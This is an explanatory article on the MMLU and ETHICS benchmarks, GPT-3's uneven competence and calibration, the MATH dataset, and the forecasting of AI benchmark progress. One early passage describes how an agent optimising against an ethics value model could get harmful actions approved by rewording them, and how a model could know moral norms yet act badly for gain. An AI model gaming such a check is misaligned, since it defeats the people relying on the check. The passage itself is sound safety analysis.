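A more basic objection to both ETHICS and MMLU is that knowing what people consider wrong doesn't guarantee good behavior. A language model could answer every question in Moral Scenarios correctly and still behave badly when it had something to gain, just as someone who defrauds pensioners knows that other people disapprove and may use that knowledge to avoid getting caught. To find out how a model acts, researchers have to observe its decisions. Hendrycks later worked on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which researchers have models play text adventures and record whether they lie or treat other characters badly.

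The ETHICS paper acknowledged the difference. It mentioned the view that raw intelligence and moral behaviour are independent, and it called the work "necessary but not sufficient for creating ethical AI". It also described the dataset as a way to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", where "load" meant putting the knowledge into a model through training. The researchers thought they had enough examples to test what a model had learned in pretraining, but too few to teach it ethics from scratch. So they did not claim to be giving models moral knowledge, let alone a wish to act on it.

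They also became more careful about the word "understanding". In the first abstract, they credited language models with a promising but incomplete "understanding of basic ethical knowledge". In a later version, they wrote of an "ability to predict basic human ethical judgements", which does not imply that a model grasps the reasons for those judgements or cares about them.

Their best reply to the objection is that one system can have the moral knowledge while another acts. The delivery robot in the example acts only to earn points, but it goes around the child because a separate model lowers the value of pushing past. That model doesn't have to be morally good as long as it accurately predicts what people would condemn.

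This reply depends on the value model staying accurate while another system searches for actions the model will approve. The paper has some discouraging examples. A small fine-tuned model gave a 63% probability that it was wrong to command a woman to get sterilised to improve the gene pool. When the narrator "advised" her instead, the probability fell to 37%. In another sentence about sterilisation, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. An agent told to avoid anything above 50% could have got such actions approved by rewording them. Hendrycks and colleagues reported these failures themselves and asked for tests of how such models perform under optimisation pressure, meaning a systematic search for their mistakes.

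A developer can fine-tune a model on the tens of thousands of training examples in ETHICS and use it to score any action that someone describes. MMLU is less suited to this use because it has almost no training questions, and a model answers each question with only a letter. At most, MMLU can show whether a model has knowledge that a developer might then use.

High scores in law also may not be "crucial" for alignment. Most people couldn't pass a bar exam but still obey the law, partly because they avoid doubtful cases or ask a lawyer. An AI system that checked with a person before doing anything unusual might also need only modest legal knowledge.

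Later evidence gives this doubt some support. Scale Labs graded language models on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, and found that their answers met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harm but fewer than half of those for weighing competing moral considerations. Training had apparently taught the models to give harmless answers without making them good at moral reasoning. The ETHICS paper implies that such models would go wrong in cases their training did not cover, which is why it calls for machines that understand the law and don't merely follow a list of rules.

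## Why did the authors look for uneven competence, and what did they find?

Hendrycks and colleagues' second stated aim in 2020 was to find the subjects in which a model is weak. An average score cannot reveal these. A model that scored 44% in all 57 subjects would have almost the same average as GPT-3, which did well in some subjects and no better than guessing in others. Hendrycks and colleagues thought their test's breadth and narrow subjects made it "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots".

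The authors found that GPT-3's accuracy varied widely by subject, which they called lopsided performance. They also found that its confidence was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right.

### GPT-3's best and worst subjects

These are few-shot results for the largest GPT-3.

| Subject or group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy (best subject) | 69% |
| All social sciences | 50.4% |
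| All "Other" subjects | 48.8% |
| College Medicine | 47.4% |
| All humanities | 40.8% |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 36.7% |
| College Mathematics | 35.0% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 29.9% |
| College Chemistry (worst subject) | 26% |

GPT-3's average scores in the four subject groups were within 14 points of each other, but its scores in individual subjects ranged over 43 points, so reporting only the four averages would hide most of the unevenness. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or mathematical and involved a lot of calculation. UnifiedQA's scores were also uneven, so GPT-3 was not the only model with this problem.

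GPT-3 also did better in some advanced subjects than in elementary ones. It scored higher in College Medicine than in Elementary Mathematics, so the authors remarked that it learns topics in a "pedagogically unusual order". This matters because people use exam results to infer skills that the exams don't directly test. A patient can reasonably assume that a doctor who has passed medical exams can also work out a dose, but a tester would have to check GPT-3's arithmetic separately from its medical knowledge.

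Some of the differences may be luck. In a subject with 100 questions, the minimum, a different choice of questions could easily raise or lower a score by four or five points. College Chemistry's 26% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the five-point difference between College Mathematics and Elementary Mathematics could be chance. The difference of more than 17 points between College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics is much harder to attribute to chance.

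The authors suspected, but did not test, that people have the opposite profile, with mastery of several subjects but less breadth. In 2024 Hendrycks stressed the similarity between people and models more. He told The Cognitive Revolution that human abilities are "quite lopsided and strange" too, because people are good at reading social cues but bad at arithmetic, which ought to be easier.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

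Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did badly at calculation partly because it picked up declarative knowledge more easily than procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts, such as that multiplication comes before addition, while procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as carrying out a calculation in the right order.

They illustrated this with PEMDAS, the acronym that American schools use for the order of operations. GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence about what the letters stand for: parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction. But when the authors gave it (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3 instead of 4. Ignoring the parentheses, which the rule puts first, gives 3.

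The explanation is plausible because textbooks and websites often state the order of operations, and a model trained on such text can learn to repeat the rule without learning to follow it. A single sum illustrates this but does not prove it. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask a model about many rules and then check whether it follows them.

According to the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Mancoridis and others found in 2025 that models which pass tests about a concept can still fail to use it. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their finding is a more general version of what the MMLU researchers suspected from arithmetic.

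The distinction also limits what MMLU can show. A high score in a subject such as Clinical Knowledge could come mostly from declarative knowledge, and a user might wrongly take the score as evidence that the model can treat patients.

### Did GPT-3 know when it was wrong?

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The authors wrote that "we should not trust a model's prediction unless the model is calibrated".

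Their practical reason is that people usually ask a model questions whose answers they can't check themselves. A hospital using a calibrated model could act on diagnoses given with 95% confidence, expecting about one in 20 to be wrong, and send the doubtful cases to a doctor. If only 70% of those confident diagnoses were right, the hospital would make six times as many mistakes as it expected.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. A model that guessed at random on every MMLU question and always reported 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

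The authors measured calibration in two ways. For each subject, they compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy. They also calculated the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To find this, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares accuracy with confidence in each group:

RMS calibration error = √[ Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*) × (*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*)² ]

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *nᵢ* is the number in group *i*, *aᵢ* is the share of that group that is correct, and *cᵢ* is the group's average confidence.

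Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The error is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second. The weighted average of the squared errors is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.054, and its square root, the RMS error, is about 23%. A plain weighted average of the two errors would be 18%, which is lower because squaring gives more weight to large errors.

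The RMS error can also reveal problems that don't show up when average confidence is compared with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, regardless of whether they are right. Its average confidence equals its accuracy because the overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out, but its RMS error is 20%.

GPT-3 did poorly on both measures. In zero-shot testing, its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 points, and its RMS error in Elementary Mathematics was 19.4%. Giving it five solved examples reduced the largest difference to 14 points.

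The authors also checked whether GPT-3 was more confident in the subjects it was better at. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63 zero-shot and 0.81 few-shot. They described the zero-shot relationship as weak, which seems harsh, since confidence still accounts for about 40% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. But a high correlation doesn't imply good calibration, because a model that was 20 points too confident in every subject would have a correlation of 1.

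GPT-3 could also be confidently wrong on individual questions. One question asked for the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells (those other than eggs and sperm), and GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, which makes 23 pairs. The authors found that many of its confident mistakes were similarly correct answers to slightly different questions. A person could make the same mistake, so such errors are easy to overlook.

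### Was this a safety aim?

Hendrycks had connected this kind of research with safety since 2016. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, published that October, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied how to tell when a model has made a mistake or received an input unlike its training data. They wrote that estimating when a model is in error "is of great concern to AI Safety", and gave the example of a medical system that makes confident diagnoses when it should refer difficult cases to a person.

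They found that confidence could be misleading by itself. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits gave an average confidence of 91% when they fed it random noise. But models tended to be less confident when wrong than when right, so a simple detector could flag the least confident answers. For a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its method was still a hard baseline to beat five years later.

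Hendrycks continued this work with Mantas Mazeika, another MMLU author, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). They trained models on unrelated examples so that the models would learn to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. This reduced one model's RMS calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3% on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. They said that a model involved in decisions should indicate when it is trustworthy. The MMLU paper cites this work for the RMS measure, so two of the paper's seven authors were using a tool from their own earlier research on reliability.

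This makes it quite likely that Hendrycks, at least, had a safety motive for the calibration tests. A model that can detect its own likely mistakes can flag them for human help before it does damage. In 2020 the authors also used the word "worryingly" to introduce the finding that GPT-3's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, which suggests the same motive.

But plenty of researchers cared about reliability without working on AI safety. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) worked on Hendrycks and Gimpel's problem and described it as an ordinary difficulty of deployment, because developers have little control over what users feed into a system. Besides their safety reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a commercial one, that unflagged mistakes could limit the adoption of machine learning. The MMLU authors gave calibration only a paragraph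 and two charts, and did not mention AI safety when they discussed it.

The scores by subject are weak evidence of a safety motive. A paper introducing a test with 57 subjects would normally report which ones were hard, and a developer who only wants a better product needs to know this as much as a safety researcher does. The calibration tests are better evidence, because measuring accuracy on MMLU did not require them and they continued a line of research that Hendrycks had already called important for safety.

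### From weak mathematics scores to the MATH dataset

Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his colleagues noticed the poor results in science and mathematics around the time they published MMLU, and that this "incentivized us to look more specifically at the STEM topics". This led them to create MATH, which they released in March 2021, six months after MMLU. Forecasters later tried to predict how well models would score on it.

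*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high school competitions. Five of its eight authors had worked on MMLU. They did not give MMLU's results as their reason for making a new test, but they noted that MMLU had only a few hundred mathematics questions, all multiple choice. In MATH, a model has to write its answer, which a program compares with the correct one, so guessing hardly helps.

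The models they tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems right. The authors also gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Their experiments also bear on GPT-3's trouble with calculation in MMLU. In that test a model must pick a letter without writing any working, while a person sitting the same exam could use scratch paper. This restriction might have held GPT-3 back. But when Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-2, its predecessor, write out its steps before answering MATH problems, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They thought early mistakes in the working led to further ones. A smaller version of GPT-2 that could read the whole correct solution except the final answer still got only about 40% of the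 answers right. Lack of scratch paper was evidently not GPT-2's main problem, although GPT-3 might have made better use of written steps.

The stated purpose of MATH had little to do with safety. The authors valued mathematics for its use throughout the sciences and as a test of problem-solving, and they released 23 gigabytes of practice problems to help fix the weakness that the test measured. They returned to error detection in one paragraph, using Hendrycks and Gimpel's method. GPT-2 was often close to 100% confident, and its confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

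### Uneven profiles in *A Definition of AGI*

Five years after MMLU, Hendrycks made unevenness central to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika were also authors, so four of MMLU's seven authors worked on the paper.

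They based their list of ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. For each ability they described tasks like those in human intelligence tests, such as recalling a story, mentally folding a shape or working out an unstated rule. They then judged how well two OpenAI models could do these tasks.

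| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

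Most of MMLU would fall under the first three rows, where GPT-5 got 29 of 30 points. It got only 28 of the other 70, so a text-only exam could have made it look much closer to a well-educated adult than it was. Mathematics, GPT-3's weakest area in 2020, had become one of the strongest. Both models in the table still got zero of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, so knowing more had not fixed the problem that the calibration tests found.

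The authors also warned that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may seem to remember a project because its user puts all the relevant documents in the prompt each time. This works for short tasks, but it takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable when the work lasts for weeks.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected to the equal weights. A system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything from one session to the next, and he doubted that such a system could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that other weights could be reasonable, that a system scoring 90% overall without long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and that testers should report the whole profile along with the total. *Measuring Progress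 Toward AGI* (2026), a similar proposal, compares systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties and also presents the results as a profile.

Another difficulty is that the tasks leave room for judgement. The authors accepted that different graders could reach different scores. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

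MMLU became best known for its average score, the kind of single number that Hendrycks later warned about. When companies launched new models, they usually reported the average and left out the 57 subject scores. Law makes up about 13% of the questions, so a model that scored 60% in law and 92% in everything else would average about 88%. Readers of the announcement couldn't tell it from a model that scored 88% in every subject. Anyone who ran the test could still see the subject scores, but the aim of exposing blind spots had little influence on how most people encountered MMLU.

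### How uneven are models now?

Researchers now often call such performance "jagged", and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The paper also describes an experiment in which a small network had to make predictions from a set of simpler sums. The network learned some of the sums better than others, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. If large models learn in a similar way, they could acquire an advanced skill without fully mastering the elementary skills it builds on, as GPT-3 seemed to do.

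Recent models still have large gaps in ability, especially in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual problems that require looking back at an image repeatedly, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was very strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. The test concentrates on one kind of task, so it shows that such gaps can be very large but not how common they are.

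Models also still have trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the company's test of factual knowledge but hallucinated more than the leading models.

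## Was the test built to inform forecasts of AI progress?

Within a year of MMLU's release, three of its seven authors were using it in a contest to forecast AI progress. Forecasting would count as a safety motive, because people can prepare for a dangerous ability only if they expect it. But the authors did not state this purpose in their paper, and their later comments suggest that forecasting was mostly a use Jacob Steinhardt found for the test once it existed.

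### What the authors wrote and said

In the January 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues did not mention predicting AI progress or give an expected score for any future year. They did call the test a lasting goalpost and discuss whether larger models would solve it. The closest they came to mentioning forecasts was a remark that the test could be used "to track important shortcomings", which implies measuring models repeatedly. Forecasters need a record of past scores, but researchers also keep such records to see which model is ahead.

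MMLU turned out to be a convenient forecasting target because its questions are fixed, it produces a single number, and in 2020 there was a wide gap between random guessing and the expert estimate. These features are little evidence of why it was made, since anyone who wanted a durable benchmark would have wanted them too.

The best evidence from around that time is an interview Steinhardt gave in June 2021, nine months after the test appeared. Steinhardt was a Berkeley professor, and Hendrycks was one of his students. In Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), a podcast episode from an AI research company, he said he had recently become "really obsessed with this idea of measurement" and compared AI with climate change, where scientists had measured rising temperatures long before heat waves and fires made the problem obvious. Those measurements also helped people see the extreme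 weather as part of a trend.

Steinhardt wanted researchers to do the same for AI: decide what to worry about, find reliable ways to measure it, and "even build a forecast of how they'll further change over time". He gave the 57-subject test as an example of measuring capabilities. He also told Imbue that sudden jumps in ability worried him more than smooth improvement, which is easier to predict. The pandemic also influenced his thinking. He stopped most of his machine learning research for three months to work on COVID, and concluded that the real heroes were people who had prepared in advance, such as the developers of mRNA vaccines.

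Later in the interview, he distinguished datasets that other researchers compete on from data collected to understand something. He said some of his work with Hendrycks was closer to the second kind and was "just trying to forecast capabilities".

This is good evidence of what Steinhardt valued in 2021 but weaker evidence of why the group built MMLU in the summer of 2020. He did not say which work with Hendrycks he meant, and by June 2021 they may already have been preparing the forecasting contest. He also gave Hendrycks most of the credit for the group's datasets and said Hendrycks had been collecting them before Steinhardt came to Berkeley. In his own account of MMLU, Hendrycks describes going from ethics to law and then to every other exam, and he does not mention forecasting.

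Steinhardt wanted better forecasting for safety reasons. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he wrote that AI would probably transform society in the coming decades. For the effects to be good, he thought, "we need better forecasting of AI capabilities", better tools for aligning AI systems, and people ready to respond.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group published forecasts that it had commissioned through Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. Steinhardt selected the questions, and students including Hendrycks and Collin Burns helped to design them. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, came from Steinhardt's group. Of the other two, one tested whether models could recognise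 actions in videos, and the other tested whether they could classify small photographs subtly altered to fool them. Two more questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use.

The choice fits what Steinhardt had said in June. He had named mathematics and law among the few areas where models were still weak, and had said that robustness, meaning reliable performance under unusual or hostile conditions, was worth measuring. The contest included measures of capability and a measure of robustness, so it could show which was improving faster.

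The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 per question. They increased from $3,000 for the 2022 round to $12,000 for the 2025 round. Professional forecasters are usually paid according to a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score when they report what they really believe.

One such rule uses the squared error. Suppose the question is whether any model will exceed 60% on MMLU by a certain date. If it happens, the outcome counts as 1, and if not, as 0. The penalty is the square of the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a penalty of

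0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and says 90%, she expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

More generally, someone who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. An overly cautious forecast of 50% has the same expected penalty, 0.25.

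The Hypermind forecasters gave a distribution over possible scores rather than a single probability. The distribution shows both their best guess and how unsure they were. The penalty used to score a single probability can be extended to a distribution, for example by adding up the penalties for many thresholds (above 50%, above 51%, and so on).

The contest had some practical weaknesses. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters sometimes had to appear more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, an independent forecaster who took part, complained that a fixed prize pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, because helping a rival could cost them money. The rewards were also small, averaging about $80 per person per benchmark over four years, based on Steinhardt's estimate that 60 to 70 people forecast each benchmark.

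Steinhardt later confirmed in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts, and guessed that it had paid Hypermind directly. That fits Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, which records a March 2021 contract of $147,180 for forecasts on AI development. But Open Philanthropy did not name the contest there, and the sum is almost five times the prize money, so the contract may have covered other costs or forecasts.

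Open Philanthropy described the contract as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, so it evidently saw forecasting as useful for safety. But the funding came in March 2021, six months after MMLU's release, so it is weak evidence about why the test was made. Steinhardt also thought the funding had mainly affected whether he used Hypermind or its competitor Good Judgment, which suggests he would have commissioned forecasts without it.

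### The first results, June 2022

| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Best actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Altered photographs (CIFAR-10 robust accuracy) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The best MMLU score was about 50% when the forecasters started. They expected it to rise about 7 points in the first year, but it rose nearly 18. The results for MMLU and MATH both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer.

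Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 52% by 2025. He wrote then that such progress "still just seems wild to me". Models reached 50.3% three years early. He suspected a typical machine learning researcher would have made a worse prediction than he had. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

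The small prizes and restrictive interface might explain part of the forecasters' error, but Steinhardt could check this against a separate forecast. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the forecast's width. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means the group had seen only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), an invited talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, he again described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

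The MATH result depended heavily on timing, though. Google published the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts were due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been around 7%, and the forecasters' 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The MMLU result is less dramatic but depended less on timing, because several models had raised the record over the year.

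Steinhardt's main conclusion was about safety. Performance had fallen short of the forecast on the robustness benchmark but exceeded the forecasts on the other three. He found this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were progressing quickly and safety properties slowly.

This conclusion is plausible, but the contest is weak evidence for it. It included only one robustness benchmark, and the result was less than four points from the forecast and within the range forecasters had considered possible. The clearest contrast was between language and vision, since the ordinary video benchmark had exceeded its forecast by only two points. Language models were also attracting enormous investment at the time, so the slower progress on altered photographs could partly reflect how few people were working on that kind of vision.

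### Better forecasts for 2023

After the first round, Steinhardt encouraged other researchers to register predictions and published his own in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group, including MMLU author Collin Burns, had spent an hour on the forecasts. His MMLU forecast shows how to use past scores to predict future ones.

He started with 67.5%, the score of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Minerva scored about 75% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model as good as Chinchilla overall and as good as Minerva in science would gain

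(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. He then estimated that models tested with a few examples had been improving by 1.2 points a month. Benchmarks often slow down after early gains, so he assumed three quarters of that pace:

0.75 × 1.2 × 12 = 10.8 points, giving 85%.

His more cautious estimate, based on specific improvements he thought were easy to make, was 79.2%. If progress did not slow, the score would be about 89%. He also allowed an 18% chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model in the next year. Papers reporting such models had appeared about 1.7 times a year, and if they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is *e*^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18. He settled on a median forecast of 83%.

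GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had been somewhat too low but had considered such a score quite possible. He would have missed by more if he had simply added a year's growth, at 1.2 points a month, to Chinchilla's 67.5%, which gives only 81.9%. He made up much of the difference by also counting Minerva's skill in science before anyone had built the combined model.

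In *AI forecasting two years in*, published in 2023, he compared his forecast with three others. These came from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, and from a tournament run by Karger and colleagues. In the tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, tried to persuade each other.

| Forecasters | Prediction for MMLU | Result |
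|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Median of 83% for June 2023 | Slightly low |
| Metaculus users | Similar to Steinhardt's, with slightly faster progress overall | Slightly better than Steinhardt across MMLU and MATH |
| Hypermind forecasters | Median of 72.5% in July 2022 | Far too low |
| AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament | Forecasts for 2024 and 2030 only | Not directly comparable |

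Hypermind's forecasters had again missed badly, even though Steinhardt had said publicly that their 72.5% forecast seemed too low. He thought developers could reach 74.2% by combining the strengths of two existing models. The contest stayed open for a month after he published his reasoning.

GPT-4's score could not show how well the tournament's participants had done, because their earliest forecasts were for 2024. Steinhardt therefore used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 in place of the 2024 result. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile. The superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of a score above their own 95th percentile. This method judges one forecast by another, but the Metaculus users had an extra year of information.

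He concluded that AI experts had done better than the superforecasters, which reversed his impression from the year before. He suggested that experts who register forecasts may be better informed than other experts, and that people think more carefully about a formal prediction with money at stake than about a casual remark. He also cautioned that he was judging his own skill on only two results.

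The later rounds yielded less information about MMLU. In July 2022, Metaculus users expected 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The first figure was probably close, since Hendrycks said in September 2024 that the best models were still in the high 80s. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) drew 47 forecasters and was due to be settled on 30 June 2025, but months later the site still listed it as awaiting resolution. By then the question had lost most of its interest because models were close to the top of the scale. Lifland ranked 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 round. He wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* that this was slightly above average, even though he and the crowd had both missed badly on two questions.

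### What can a policymaker learn from such forecasts?

The forecasts could have given governments an early warning. By mid-2022, Metaculus users expected a single model to exceed the expert estimate on MMLU within three years. A government that took this seriously could have started planning for cheap software that could answer the questions used to license doctors and lawyers. Officials who saw that professional forecasters had underestimated progress on both MMLU and MATH also had a reason to plan for faster progress than their advisers expected.

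But such a warning can fail when ability jumps, the case that worried Steinhardt most. Minerva raised the MATH record by more than 40 points in one day, and nobody could have predicted the date of that jump by extrapolating from a score of 7%. Developers may also know much more than the public. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the Karger tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before its release. A policymaker could sometimes learn more by asking developers than by consulting a forecast.

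It is also hard to translate a benchmark score into effects on the world. An official who sees MMLU scores rise from 70% to 85% can't tell from this how many lawyers will lose work, or whether a model can help someone make a weapon. People who agree on future scores can still disagree about these effects. Lifland argued that contests would be more useful if people who expected advanced AI soon and people who expected it much later identified the questions that divided them. Forecasters could then concentrate on those questions instead of extrapolating benchmark scores.

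Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, reviewed a survey of 421 people who had made predictions for the end of 2025. None of the survey's five benchmarks was a general knowledge exam like MMLU.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
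| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is the level that human experts reached.

The forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so underestimation was much less common than in 2022. But these forecasters were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and the survey's organisers had recruited mainly through X and their own newsletter. Hypermind's forecasters were a more general group and had less information to work from.

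They did worse on real-world effects. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, a question closer to a policymaker's concerns. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI counted this as an underestimate and found that many forecasters had doubted models could meaningfully help people without expertise. Those doubts are better evidence of a mistake than the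 30% estimate, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

### The measures that replaced MMLU

As MMLU approached saturation, forecasters turned to benchmarks like those in the survey, most of which require a model to complete a task instead of choosing an answer. The change also reflects the survey organisers' concern about whether AI might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress and make it harder to control. A test of law and virology has little bearing on that. Metaculus still lists questions about exams, but the exams are harder, such as GPQA Diamond, which tests advanced science, and Humanity's Last Exam.

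Like MMLU, the newer benchmarks leave forecasters little room to predict further gains if progress is fast. The best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. A high score on RE-Bench also does not show that a model could take over AI research. Epoch AI pointed out that the benchmark's tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

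Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks that models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours. Unlike the percentage of correct answers on an exam, a time horizon has no upper limit, so forecasters can in principle keep extending the same trend for as long as models improve.

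Finding suitable tasks is difficult. To measure a time horizon of a week, an evaluator needs week-long tasks and a good estimate of how long people take to do them. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), podcast host Daniel Filan and METR researcher David Rein discussed the cost of these estimates and how closely the tasks need to resemble real work.

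## What ties did the authors have to AI safety in 2020, and what do they show?

What the authors were doing before September 2020 is better evidence of why they built MMLU than Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which came later. Two of the seven had clear ties to AI safety. Hendrycks had worked on it since 2016, and Steinhardt had co-written one of the field's best-known papers. There is much less evidence about the other five. Nothing in the authors' careers, funding or professional circle directly concerns the decision to build MMLU, so these ties can make a safety motive more likely but can't prove it.

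### Hendrycks and Steinhardt

Hendrycks wrote his first paper in 2016, as an undergraduate. It introduced the GELU, an activation function, which is a formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through it. A common choice at the time, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner. The GELU smooths the corner:

GELU(*x*) = *x* × Φ(*x*)

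Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below *x*. An input of 1 becomes 0.84, and an input of −1 becomes −0.16.

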